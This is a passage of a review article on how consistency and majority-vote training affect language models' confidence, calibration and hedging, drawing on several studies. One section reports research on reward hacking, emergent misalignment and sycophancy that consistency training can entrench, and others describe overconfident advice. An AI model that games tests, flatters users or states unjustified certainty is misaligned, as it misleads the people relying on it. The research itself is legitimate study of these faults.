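| 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
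| 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Agreement rises by 40 percentage points and accuracy by 7. Doubling the odds of "yes" is correct when a new piece of evidence is twice as likely if "yes" is true as if "no" is true. After four updates, the model answers as if it had received four independent pieces of such evidence, but it has received only a count of its own replies. A question that starts at 0.52 reaches 0.95 after the same four updates, so a near-tie becomes hard to distinguish from a question with moderate evidence.

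Real updates cover only part of this distance, so the doubling is an upper bound. The theorem shows that the probability of the initial majority answer still converges to 1 if the same answer wins every vote and each update increases its probability by a non-negligible part of the ideal amount. In the ideal case, each update eventually multiplies the probability left for other answers by e^(−1/β), which is one half in this example.

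The assumption that the same answer always wins is reasonable when each vote has many replies, but it is weakest for near-ties. If "yes" has a probability of 0.52 and each vote has nine replies, "no" wins about 45 percent of the votes. The final verdict could then depend on luck in the early rounds of training, and a second training run might settle on the opposite one.

The theorem also implies that hedged and plain replies giving the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to each other as the other answers disappear. Suppose a model's replies are 30 percent a plain "yes", 30 percent "probably yes" and 40 percent a plain "no". If the vote counts only verdicts, "yes" wins, and the model ends up answering "yes" half the time and "probably yes" the other half. If "yes" and "probably yes" count as different answers, "no" wins with 40 percent, although most of the replies leaned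 towards "yes". A developer who uses majority voting for advice therefore has to be careful about which replies count as the same answer. Even a vote on verdicts alone doesn't teach the model to hedge where it previously didn't.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues checked the theorem on four mathematics problems, using 1,024 replies per vote. At the start, the leading answer to each problem had only 7 to 15 percent of the replies, with the rest spread over many alternatives. After 50 updates, it had between 98.5 and 99.8 percent. An answer only had to be slightly more common than any other, even without a majority, for the training to make it nearly certain.

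In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model matched or beat a version trained with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while agreement among its replies kept rising. The researchers tuned four training settings for five different rewards, and performance eventually fell with nearly every combination. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed at around 1,000 updates.

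The timing varied a lot between models. He and colleagues tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward based on the correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B this measure had collapsed by update 40, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B it was close to zero by update 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already received further training, stayed above 80 percent throughout. The difference fits their explanation that sharpening helps for as long as the answers a model gives most often tend to be right.

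The rewards also failed in different ways. Majority voting caused a gradual decline. Rewarding the total probability of a reply led to very short replies, since every additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because a model can assign very high probability to the next word in a phrase it keeps repeating. Training an AI adviser this way could therefore make its replies worse as well as less uncertain.

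To see whether training corrected errors or just entrenched them, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy-based reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Small datasets prevented collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, who gave every run 600 updates but varied the number of problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more did not. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did. They argue that a model can overfit a few problems without changing much in general. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model had moved from its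 starting point, reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

Training on 32 problems avoided collapse but didn't preserve uncertainty, and the model's answers to those problems still became almost unanimous. In another run, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, all the majority answers were wrong and the votes were converging, yet the model's accuracy on other competition problems had improved. A developer who checked only those other problems would have thought the training had succeeded and missed that the model was growing more certain of 32 wrong answers.

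These are mathematics problems with a known solution, so a model that settles on one answer has at least some chance of being completely right. He and colleagues did not test questions on which the available evidence supports only 60 percent confidence. The theorem's mechanism doesn't depend on the subject, but no one has measured how quickly it would act on such questions or how soon a model would collapse.

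### How questions affect each other

The theorem treats each question separately, so it can't explain why collapse depends on the number of problems. Ding attributes this to all the questions sharing one network. In his mathematical model, the log-odds for each question have a part specific to that question and a part common to all questions. An adviser's general tendency to say "yes" would be in the common part.

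With N questions, each one gets 1/N of the training, so the model's preference specific to that question strengthens more slowly as N grows. Training on every question strengthens the shared preference, which therefore grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. If N is large enough, a slight shared preference for one answer overwhelms the preferences specific to each question, and the model ends up giving every question the same answer.

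The questions responsible for this are the uncertain ones. With three replies per vote, a question amplifies a common lean only while its leading answer has a probability below 0.79. Ding derives a critical number of questions, which his simulations put at roughly

N = 2.6/(λ²G), with G = ln(F_max/F).

Here λ is the strength of the common part, F is the push defined earlier, and F_max is its largest value, about 0.096. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives about 370 questions if they all start at 60/40, but about 10,000 if they all start at 75/25. Training an adviser for agreement would be riskiest on a large set of close questions.

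Ding also trained a very small network to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network never collapsed when he designed it so that the common part cancelled out, and collapse returned when he put the common part back. That is good evidence for the mechanism, though only in a toy network. Forecasts of whether the network would collapse, based on its initial state, were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

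Adding a bonus for keeping the overall numbers of the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network's answers were confident and balanced but had nothing to do with the task. A developer therefore can't rule out this kind of failure by checking that a model answers "yes" about half the time.

Majority votes have another weakness, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate into two parts. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or a small sample of replies may happen to elect a different answer. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote picks the wrong one is

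U = B + (1 − 2B)V,

where B is 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the sampled vote differs from the most probable answer.

Sampling more replies reduces V, but this helps only when B is 0. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time. The right answer wins about 27 percent of votes with nine replies but only about 12 percent of votes with 33, so the larger vote is more consistent but also more often wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside help, since it can be just as decisive as a right one.

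The paper therefore concentrates on errors that come from small samples. Its method makes more cautious updates on questions where the vote is divided. This slows sharpening where the model has most doubt, but the updates still push the model towards the answer selected from its own replies. In tests of five models on six benchmarks, the method equalled or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations.

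Entropy rewards did worse in the same tests than in Prabhudesai and colleagues' work. Training collapsed in 11 of the 30 combinations with their reward, compared with three for ordinary majority voting and two for the new method. Wang and colleagues did their own runs of the competing methods and reported the final result of each run rather than the best intermediate one. This puts methods that improve early and then deteriorate at a disadvantage, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

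### Training for consistent advice

In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) applied consistency training directly to advice about jobs and investments. They wanted a model to give equally informative recommendations to men and women who ask the same question. They took their questions from a dataset of 870, derived from more than 400 real enquiries on sites such as Reddit and Quora, with a male and a female version of each.

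They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, for 250 steps. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the reward for each reply with the average of its group, and each group here contained replies to both versions of a question. The reward was

R = αH + βS, with α + β = 1.

H is a helpfulness score based on the entropy of the symbols in the reply, and S is a stability score that rises as the entropies of the replies to the male and female versions get closer. The weight β here is unrelated to the penalty in the majority-vote theorem.

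This entropy also differs from the one that Prabhudesai and colleagues minimise, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Prabhune and colleagues measure how varied the symbols are in the finished text. Two replies can have the same variety of symbols and give opposite advice. "Buy stocks, not bonds" and "buy bonds, not stocks" contain exactly the same words, so a man could receive one and a woman the other, and the stability score would not fall. Two replies with the same recommendation could also score badly because one has a wider vocabulary.

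The average gap in entropy between men and women shrank. For job questions, entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. For investment questions, it went from 4.35 to 4.45 for men and from 4.56 to 4.48 for women. But neither original gap was statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.07 and 0.16), so it isn't clear that there was much inconsistency to remove.

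The results for individual questions are no stronger. Of the 51 questions Prabhune and colleagues list, three showed a significant gap before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three in 51 tests. Both significant gaps after training were on investment questions that had shown no sign of a gap before. One of these questions was about giving up a government pension for a higher salary.

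Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may not capture what users mean by consistency, and that a larger model might behave differently. They did not report any measure of calibration or how often the model repeated a verdict when asked the same question again. The experiment therefore does not show whether the training made the model's recommendations more uniform, or whether it made the model overconfident or underconfident.

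## Whether more consistent models are more overconfident

The sharpening theorem shows how a reward for agreement could make a model certain without giving it new evidence. Whether this matters in practice depends on three questions that people often conflate. Do a model's consistent answers tend to be right? Does ordinary training raise confidence more than accuracy, even without a reward for consistency? Does training for consistency cause additional harm? There is a good deal of evidence on the first two questions and very little on the third.

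### Agreement as a sign of correctness

A company that can't check a model's answers may ask the same question many times and trust the most frequent answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) audits this practice. Participants in a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, gave three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard questions from the AIME mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each. They asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1 and collected 265,000 answers.

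Ding measured consistency as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one. On the science questions, GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had a consistency of at least 80 percent in 77 percent of its results, and 48 percent of those results were wrong. Its most consistent answers were therefore right only about half the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They were still more accurate than its other answers, because GPT-4.1 was right in 48 percent of all its science results and so must have been right only about a third of the time when its answers were more divided.

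The audit also shows that a more consistent model isn't always more overconfident. The table gives the science results for two comparisons, each on a single set of questions. The last column uses the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

| Comparison | Model | Average share of most common answer | Most common answer right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 0.36 |
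| First | GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 51% | 0.33 |
| Second | GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 0.30 |
| Second | GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 0.41 |

Greater consistency did not worsen calibration as long as accuracy rose at least as much. In each comparison, the larger model was 7 percentage points more consistent. GPT-4.1 mini was also 11 points more accurate than nano, so its calibration error was slightly smaller. GPT-4.1 had no such accuracy advantage over mini, and its calibration error was the largest of all.

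These models are old, and the course participants didn't record which versions they used or when. Ding therefore repeated the second comparison in May 2026 with versions from April 2025, on 48 of the science questions. Both models were right on 48 percent of them, and GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in calibration. The prompts used for the table also didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When participants asked mini to reason, errors among its most consistent answers fell from 39 to 28 percent. Recent models usually reason before they answer, so the figure of 48 percent wrong may not apply to them.

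Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on newer models from Anthropic, which asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each of the 48 questions ten times. Opus was the most consistent, but it was wrong on 36 percent of the questions where at least eight of its ten answers matched, compared with 20 percent for Sonnet. Sonnet beat Opus by only two questions overall, so the ranking of the models means little. The more informative result is that a recent model can be wrong on about a third of the questions it answers consistently.

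Asking another company's model is a weaker safeguard than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet got the same 14 questions wrong, and on ten of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. They may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training texts. Ding also acknowledges that a few of the answer keys may be wrong, so some of these apparent errors may be correct answers.

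Some of the consistency depended on the order of the options rather than on the science. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order on only 56 percent of the questions, and mini on 35 percent. A model can choose the same answer fifty times in a row and then choose a different one when the order changes, so repeating one prompt overstates how stable such a model's answers are.

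### What ordinary training does to confidence

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, known as post-training. Post-training tends to improve accuracy but damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after post-training. It took the probability a model gave each answer option as the model's confidence in that option.

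On average, post-training raised accuracy from 68 to 72 percent and calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the models' public chat format, which labels the user's and the assistant's turns, raised accuracy to 73 percent and the error to 0.22. The increase in error varied widely between models. Over both steps, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

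The same researchers found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They did this for every option, right or wrong, so the models hadn't chosen the answers they were judging. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised confidence by an average of 16 percentage points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of the word "true", and 27 points when the model chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

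The model's hedging is inconsistent here, because the question and the answer are the same in both cases. Calibration was better when the answer appeared to come from the user. A developer could train the model to report the same confidence in both cases either by lowering the higher figure or by raising the lower one. Both changes would make the model equally consistent, but the first would improve its calibration and the second would worsen it.

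One likely source of the overconfidence is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confident replies. They took nearly 3,000 pairs, each with one better and one worse reply, and added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to the text.

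When two copies of the better reply differed only in their confidence scores, the reward model ArmoRM rated the high-confidence copy higher 97 percent of the time. For copies of the worse reply, it did so 87 percent of the time. ArmoRM rated the better reply above the worse one 92 percent of the time when neither had a confidence score, but only 41 percent of the time when the better reply had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence. The bias was weaker in a second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which rated high confidence above low about 60 percent of the time.

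Leng and colleagues also compared assistants before and after preference training, and found that the trained assistants stated confidence mostly near the top of the scale. Preference training with a reward model such as ArmoRM can teach an adviser to drop "about 60 percent" from its replies, even if its verdict still changes from one reply to the next.

Rewarding correct answers instead of preferred ones doesn't fix overconfidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a reward of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67 to 74 percent and its calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.24. Those figures imply that the model's average confidence was about 97 percent before training and 98 percent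 after.

The models were already extremely overconfident before reward training, although the researchers describe the training as producing extremely overconfident models. Calibration error fell in all twelve of their comparisons, mainly because the models got more answers right. The reward did not favor lower confidence. It also had little variation in confidence to act on, because in at least 94 percent of sampled replies the final answer had a probability above 0.99, whether it was right or wrong. The model's reasoning had already determined the answer by the time the model wrote it, so that probability doesn't measure whether another round of reasoning would have led to a different answer.

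Training the same small model directly on the correct answers, without a reward, reduced its calibration error to 0.07. This method maximises the log-probability of the correct answer, which is equivalent to using the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. But the model's accuracy improved by only one percentage point, compared with six when it was trained with the reward.

All of this training rewarded preferred or correct answers, not giving the same answer twice, and the models were overconfident anyway. So finding that a consistent model is overconfident doesn't show that consistency training caused it.

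### Training guard models on paraphrases

The best evidence that consistency training can improve calibration comes from guard models, which check a chatbot's replies for harmful content. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) found that rewording a reply could drastically change its safety score. One guard model gave a polite refusal a score of 0.98 and another refusal 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

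The researchers trained six open guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. For each reply, a language model wrote several paraphrases, and the guard model scored them all. The researchers calculated a single target from those scores and trained the guard model to bring every score closer to it. The training included no information about which replies were actually safe. But the target was a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so the scores for a set of paraphrases could settle at 0.6, which is close to training the model to hedge consistently.

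Average calibration error on a separate safety benchmark fell from 0.273 to 0.242. The two LLaMA Guard models, which had been badly overconfident, improved most, from 0.28 to 0.19 and from 0.26 to 0.18. The larger improvement is about 35 percent, a little less than the 40 percent that Pinneri and Louizos claim. The two Granite Guardian models started out well calibrated and got worse, from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13.

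Training left the Granite models too cautious, however, rather than overconfident. Pinneri and Louizos calculated the temperature that would best correct each model's scores. With training, the best temperature for the Granite models fell from about 1 to 0.75 and 0.57, which would make their scores more extreme. For LLaMA Guard it fell from 5 to about 3, so those models were still overconfident, but less than before. Training for consistency made both families' scores less extreme, whereas majority voting makes scores more extreme.

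The improvements described above all come from one of three ways the researchers tried setting the target. The first two used the mean and the median of the paraphrases' scores. The third, which produced the improvements, depended on how the scores were spread. If a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, it used the 25th percentile, and if a few scored much less safe, it used the 75th. Otherwise it used the 40th, a slightly cautious choice.

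The table compares the three. Its two middle columns show how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on a doubtful reply (one originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75).

| Target | Verdict changed, larger models | Verdict changed, smaller models | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52% | 59% | 0.273 |
| Mean | 14% | 3% | 0.273 |
| Median | 31% | 12% | 0.287 |
| Adjusted for spread | 29% | 32% | 0.242 |

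All three targets made verdicts on doubtful replies more consistent, the mean most of all, but only the third target improved calibration, so consistency alone can't explain the improvement. The mean tended to push scores up towards "safe", which made the models less accurate, while the third target was designed to be more cautious. Much of the gain in calibration may come from this difference in direction. The results for the mean do show that a model can become much more consistent without becoming worse calibrated on average.

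Some paraphrases may also have differed in meaning, in which case different scores would have been justified. When the model that checked the paraphrases accepted two sentences as equivalent on a standard test, it was right only 64 percent of the time, though stricter settings raised this figure.

### Training on the majority label

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses a much cruder target, a single answer, to train small language models to answer alike when a question appears in different templates. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 templates. If more than half of the answers agree, training treats that answer as correct for every template. For templates where the model is less confident, the method also pulls its answers towards the most confident ones in the majority.

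The method skips questions that have no strict majority answer. But with 15 templates, a vote of eight to seven makes the winning answer the target for all of them, just as a unanimous vote would.

Yaldiz and colleagues got well-calibrated models with the same main training formula, but they used different labels. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on which its evidence supports "yes" with 60 percent probability. If it learns from an answer key, 60 of the labels are "yes" and 40 are "no", and it scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.6. If it learns from its own majority votes, and "yes" wins every time, all 100 labels are "yes" and it scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 1. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities for whatever the labels record, which in this case is the model's own majority answer.

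The training made the models more accurate. On average across 11 datasets, the chance that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave the same answer with two different templates rose from 67 to 78 percent. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses, rose from 48 to 56. The two gains weren't always similar in size. On ANLI R3, a hard test of logical inference, agreement rose from 53 to 69 percent but F1 rose only from 31 to 36, so the model became much more consistent on a task it still did badly.

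Hejabi and colleagues didn't evaluate calibration or whether the model abstained when it should. Their training target therefore gives good reason to expect overconfidence on divided questions, but their experiment doesn't show it. They also tested an older method, swarm distillation, which pulls each template's answer distribution towards the average and could in principle preserve a 60/40 split. It raised F1 by 1.4 points but slightly reduced agreement, which suggests that the training didn't reach its target.

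### Faults that survive consistency training

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what consistency training does to a model that already has a fault. They gave open models one of four faults: reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrowly bad advice), reliance on accidental patterns in the data, or sycophancy. They then applied seven consistency methods and measured how often the fault appeared before and after, in 602 runs.

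Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 72 percent. It had no systematic effect on reliance on accidental patterns. Sycophancy decreased in only 25 percent of runs and usually got worse. In the sycophancy test, a user might wrongly suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and a sycophantic model would agree.

This is surprising because sycophancy is a form of inconsistency in which the verdict changes with the client's opinion when nothing else has changed. Two of the seven methods train the model to answer a question containing a cue, such as the client's opinion, as it would without the cue. They still increased sycophancy by an average of 19 and 10 percentage points, though the second result varied too much to be reliable. Africa and Mani point out that earlier studies applied these methods to models whose answers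 were sound when the cue was absent. Their own models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so the training carried that sycophancy over to questions with it.

They suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. As evidence, they compared the replies of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter one. The replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, where they tended to follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise. Measuring how much one model's behaviour changed when a question was reworded would be better evidence than comparing two models.

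In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained models on just one of their own replies to each question, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7 percentage points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Much of the reduction in brittle faults therefore seems to come from training a model on its own replies, while the increase in sycophancy seems to depend on how a method selects or revises those replies.

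Their theory of selection also applies to confidence. If a developer samples several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, a fault becomes more common whenever higher-scoring replies are more likely to have it. ArmoRM gave higher scores to confident replies even when they were wrong. A developer who used it this way would tend to keep the most confident reply, and a model trained on those choices would probably hedge less.

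The results are weaker evidence about the assistants people actually use. In the Llama models, sycophancy rose by 20 percentage points when consistency training started from a base model, but hardly changed when it started from a version already trained as an assistant. Africa and Mani show that consistency training can entrench an error, but they measured how often faults occurred, not whether the models became more confident than their accuracy justified.

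### Irrelevant wording and missing evidence

The guard-model results and the sharpening theorem may be compatible because answers vary for different reasons. Some variation comes from irrelevant details, such as how the client words the question, and removing it should improve calibration. Some arises because the available evidence doesn't settle the question, and removing that variation should make the model overconfident.

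The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability q, which depends on the wording and has an average of m. The variance of its verdicts is then

m(1 − m) = average of q(1 − q) + Var(q).

The first term on the right is the variation across repeats of one wording, and the second is the variation between wordings. If q is 0.8 for half the wordings and 0.4 for the other half, the total variation is 0.24, with 0.20 within wordings and 0.04 between them.

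If 0.6 is the right probability and the model states its q, it is like the adviser whose hedge varied between 80 and 40 percent. Training the model to state 0.6 for both wordings removes the influence of wording and improves its Brier score. Training that continues until the model is certain of "yes" also removes that influence, but makes the score worse than it was before training.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, provide evidence for the first half of the explanation. They estimated a model's uncertainty from how much its answers varied, and used two sets of factual questions to compare repeating one wording with spreading the same number of samples over several paraphrases. With 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, variation across four wordings separated right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of 0.87 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for a single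 wording. On the other set, six wordings raised discrimination from 0.69 to 0.72.

The improvement Cox and colleagues measured was in discrimination, although they call it calibration. They also made better use of the models' existing variation instead of training the models to be consistent.

They also compared Llama 2 before and after its training as a chatbot. When they repeated one wording 12 times, discrimination on TriviaQA was 0.88 for the base model but 0.79 for the chat model. Spreading the samples over six wordings barely changed the base model's score but raised the chat model's to 0.84, recovering about half of the discrimination lost in post-training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are even older than the models in Ding's audit, but the pattern matches Ding's result from shuffling the options. A post-trained model can answer one exact prompt consistently but give much less consistent answers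 when the same question is presented differently.

Rewarding such a model for agreement between repeated answers to one prompt would strengthen whatever answer that prompt tends to produce. Comparing its answers to different wordings of the prompt would at least reveal its sensitivity to wording, although taking a majority vote among those answers could still lead to unjustified certainty.

Cox and colleagues also show that the explanation is too simple. In their GPT-3.5 experiment with four wordings, variation between wordings alone detected wrong answers almost as well as total variation did. If wording effects were pure noise, they wouldn't help detect wrong answers. The result makes sense if wording influences the model most when it is close to undecided. Sensitivity to wording is then a sign that the model lacks evidence, even though the wording has no bearing on which answer is true.

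A developer therefore can't remove the harmless part of the variation and keep the useful part. Averaging across wordings can preserve the information in the variation by turning disagreement into an intermediate credence, whereas a majority vote discards it. This version of the explanation fits the arithmetic and the results of Cox and colleagues, but the guard model results support it only in part, since training on the mean made those models more consistent without improving their calibration.

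Very few experiments test the explanation directly. Of the consistency-training studies described here, only the guard-model study measured calibration, and it concerned safety scores rather than advice. He and colleagues tracked the collapse of majority voting on mathematics problems with definite answers. A proper test would train three copies of one model on questions for which the evidence supports known probabilities. The first copy would learn to give the same probabilities for every wording of a question, and the second to give the same verdict. The third would learn from its own unselected replies, like the control models of Africa and Mani. If the explanation is right, training should improve the Brier score of the first copy's probabilities and worsen that of the second copy's on questions with divided evidence, even if the second copy's verdicts are right more often.

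## What a hedge should match when the answers no longer vary

An experiment of that kind needs questions with known probabilities, and few real questions have them. To test whether a model hedges honestly, researchers often compare its hedge with its other answers to the same question, which are easier to collect. This comparison works while those answers vary. Once consistency training has made them uniform, a model that always says "yes" scores perfectly, and one that always says "yes, about 60 percent" scores poorly.

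### How the faithfulness measure works

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) argue in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers shouldn't state one decisively and omit the other. Their measure compares two numbers for each assertion A in a reply R to a question Q.

Decisiveness is how certain the wording sounds. It is the probability that a reader would give to the assertion, judging only by the reply:

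dec(A) = Pr[A is true | R, Q].

Intrinsic confidence is how rarely the model's other samples contradict the assertion. If k more samples make the assertions A₁ to A_k,

conf(A) = 1 − (1/k) Σ 1[A contradicts A_i],

where each contradiction counts as 1. The faithfulness of a reply with n assertions is 1 minus the average gap:

faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

In their experiments, k was 20, and another language model extracted the assertions, scored the wording and looked for contradictions. To compare models, they sorted answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence and averaged faithfulness across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because none of them hedged. Asking for hedges raised the best score to 0.70.

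In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the same idea in terms that a user could act on. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it may well give a conflicting one. They consider it easier to match a hedge to the model's internal confidence than to the truth, because the model only has to detect that its confidence is 0.6 and choose suitable words, whether or not 0.6 is accurate. They limit the argument to factual questions with a clear answer, and set aside ambiguous and contested ones.

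### Three models and one tax question

The table applies the definitions to the deduction that is 60 percent likely to be valid.

| Model's replies | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: plain "yes" 60% of the time, plain "no" 40% | 0.6 for "yes", 0.4 for "no" | 1 | 0.52 on average |
| Sharpened: always plain "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable hedge: always "probably yes, 60 percent" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

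The low faithfulness score is warranted for the model whose answers vary. When a model never hedges, its faithfulness equals its intrinsic confidence, which is the rate at which its answers agree with each other. Teaching this model to hedge would raise its score, but so would training it to answer more consistently.

The sharpened model gets a perfect score of 1, although its confidence may come only from counting its own votes. A model that always said "no" would also score 1.

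The stable hedge loses 0.4 because it expresses doubt about an assertion that no other sample contradicts. When the question is Barack Obama's year of birth, Yona and colleagues count "I think he was born in 1961" as agreeing with "1961", so a hedged sample supports the assertion as fully as a plain one. The instructions for the judging model separate the hedge from the assertion and use the hedge to score decisiveness. This separation is necessary because otherwise every hedged reply would count as a decisive statement about probability. For example, "there is a 60 percent chance that the expense is deductible" would score 1, because the model makes that whole statement flatly and never contradicts it.

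A later version of the measure, in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), doesn't solve the problem either. The judging model decides whether each sample supports the assertion, and an unclear case counts as half a point. If the judge found "60 percent" unclear, the stable hedge would have an intrinsic confidence of 0.5 and a faithfulness of 0.9. That better score would be an accident, because a judge that found "90 percent" unclear would also arrive at 0.5.

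A fourth model shows that phrasing alone can change the faithfulness score. Suppose it says "there's a 60 percent chance you can deduct it" in 60 percent of its replies and "there's a 40 percent chance you can't" in the rest. Every client hears the same credence, but the bare assertions contradict each other, so their intrinsic confidence is 0.6 and 0.4. Those figures match the stated chances, so faithfulness is 1. If training then made the model always use the first phrasing, the advice would be the same, but faithfulness would fall to 0.6 because intrinsic confidence would rise to 1 while the stated chance stayed at 60 percent.

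For a model whose verdict never changes, faithfulness equals the confidence it states. A developer who used the measure as a reward would therefore push a stated confidence of 60 percent towards 100, whatever the evidence. Refusals also distort the measure, because the judge counts them as "no contradiction". So a model that says "yes" in 30 of 100 samples, "no" in 20 and declines in 50 has an intrinsic confidence of 0.8 in "yes".

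Averaging across bands of confidence doesn't help, because a perfectly stable model leaves nine of the ten bands empty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem in models that reason at length, whose confidence often stays within a narrow range. They average over the range each model uses, which isn't possible for a perfectly stable model because its confidence doesn't vary.

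The same limitation complicates the idea that each model has its own meaning for hedge words. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model used a given hedge, such as "perhaps". Across 13 models and 11 datasets, these averages differed little between hedges. The meaning of a hedge also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting intrinsic confidence from the hedge was 0.11 within a task and 0.26 when the prediction was based on a different task.

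Liu and Cohan conclude that models' hedges don't faithfully reflect even the models' own confidence. But a model that reliably said "perhaps" when it had a 50 percent chance of being right and "probably" when it had a 70 percent chance would also show no difference in intrinsic confidence between the two, if it gave the same hedged answer each time it was asked a question. Stable answers can't explain the whole result, though, because intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1 within a task.

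### The doubt that training erases

The measure suits models whose uncertainty shows up only as variation in their answers, which describes the models of 2024 fairly well. In 2026, Yona and colleagues recognise that post-training, which tends to make models overconfident, can also remove that variation. They write that the base model is often the best guide if the goal is to be faithful to what a model knows, and they call for training methods that preserve uncertainty.

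That goal doesn't fit their formula, which samples the model in its current state. Under the formula, a sharpened model has an intrinsic confidence of 1 and should express certainty. If its hedges should match the base model instead, it should express the base model's uncertainty from before sharpening.

An adviser's hedge has to match more than the adviser's present state of mind. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has become confident of a falsehood after training on conspiracy forums. They argue that making it hedge would improve its calibration but misrepresent its internal state. By the same reasoning, one could defend the sharpened model as truthful when it says "yes", because training has made it certain. The forums at least contained claims about the world, whereas a majority vote contains no information about tax law. But the client of either model is misled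 by a sincere report.

### The answers from before the training

The most direct fix is to sample the model's answers before consistency training and require the later hedge to match how those answers split. Measured against the earlier 60/40 split, the stable hedge has a faithfulness of 1, the sharpened model 0.6 and the divided model 0.52, which is the order expected from their Brier penalties.

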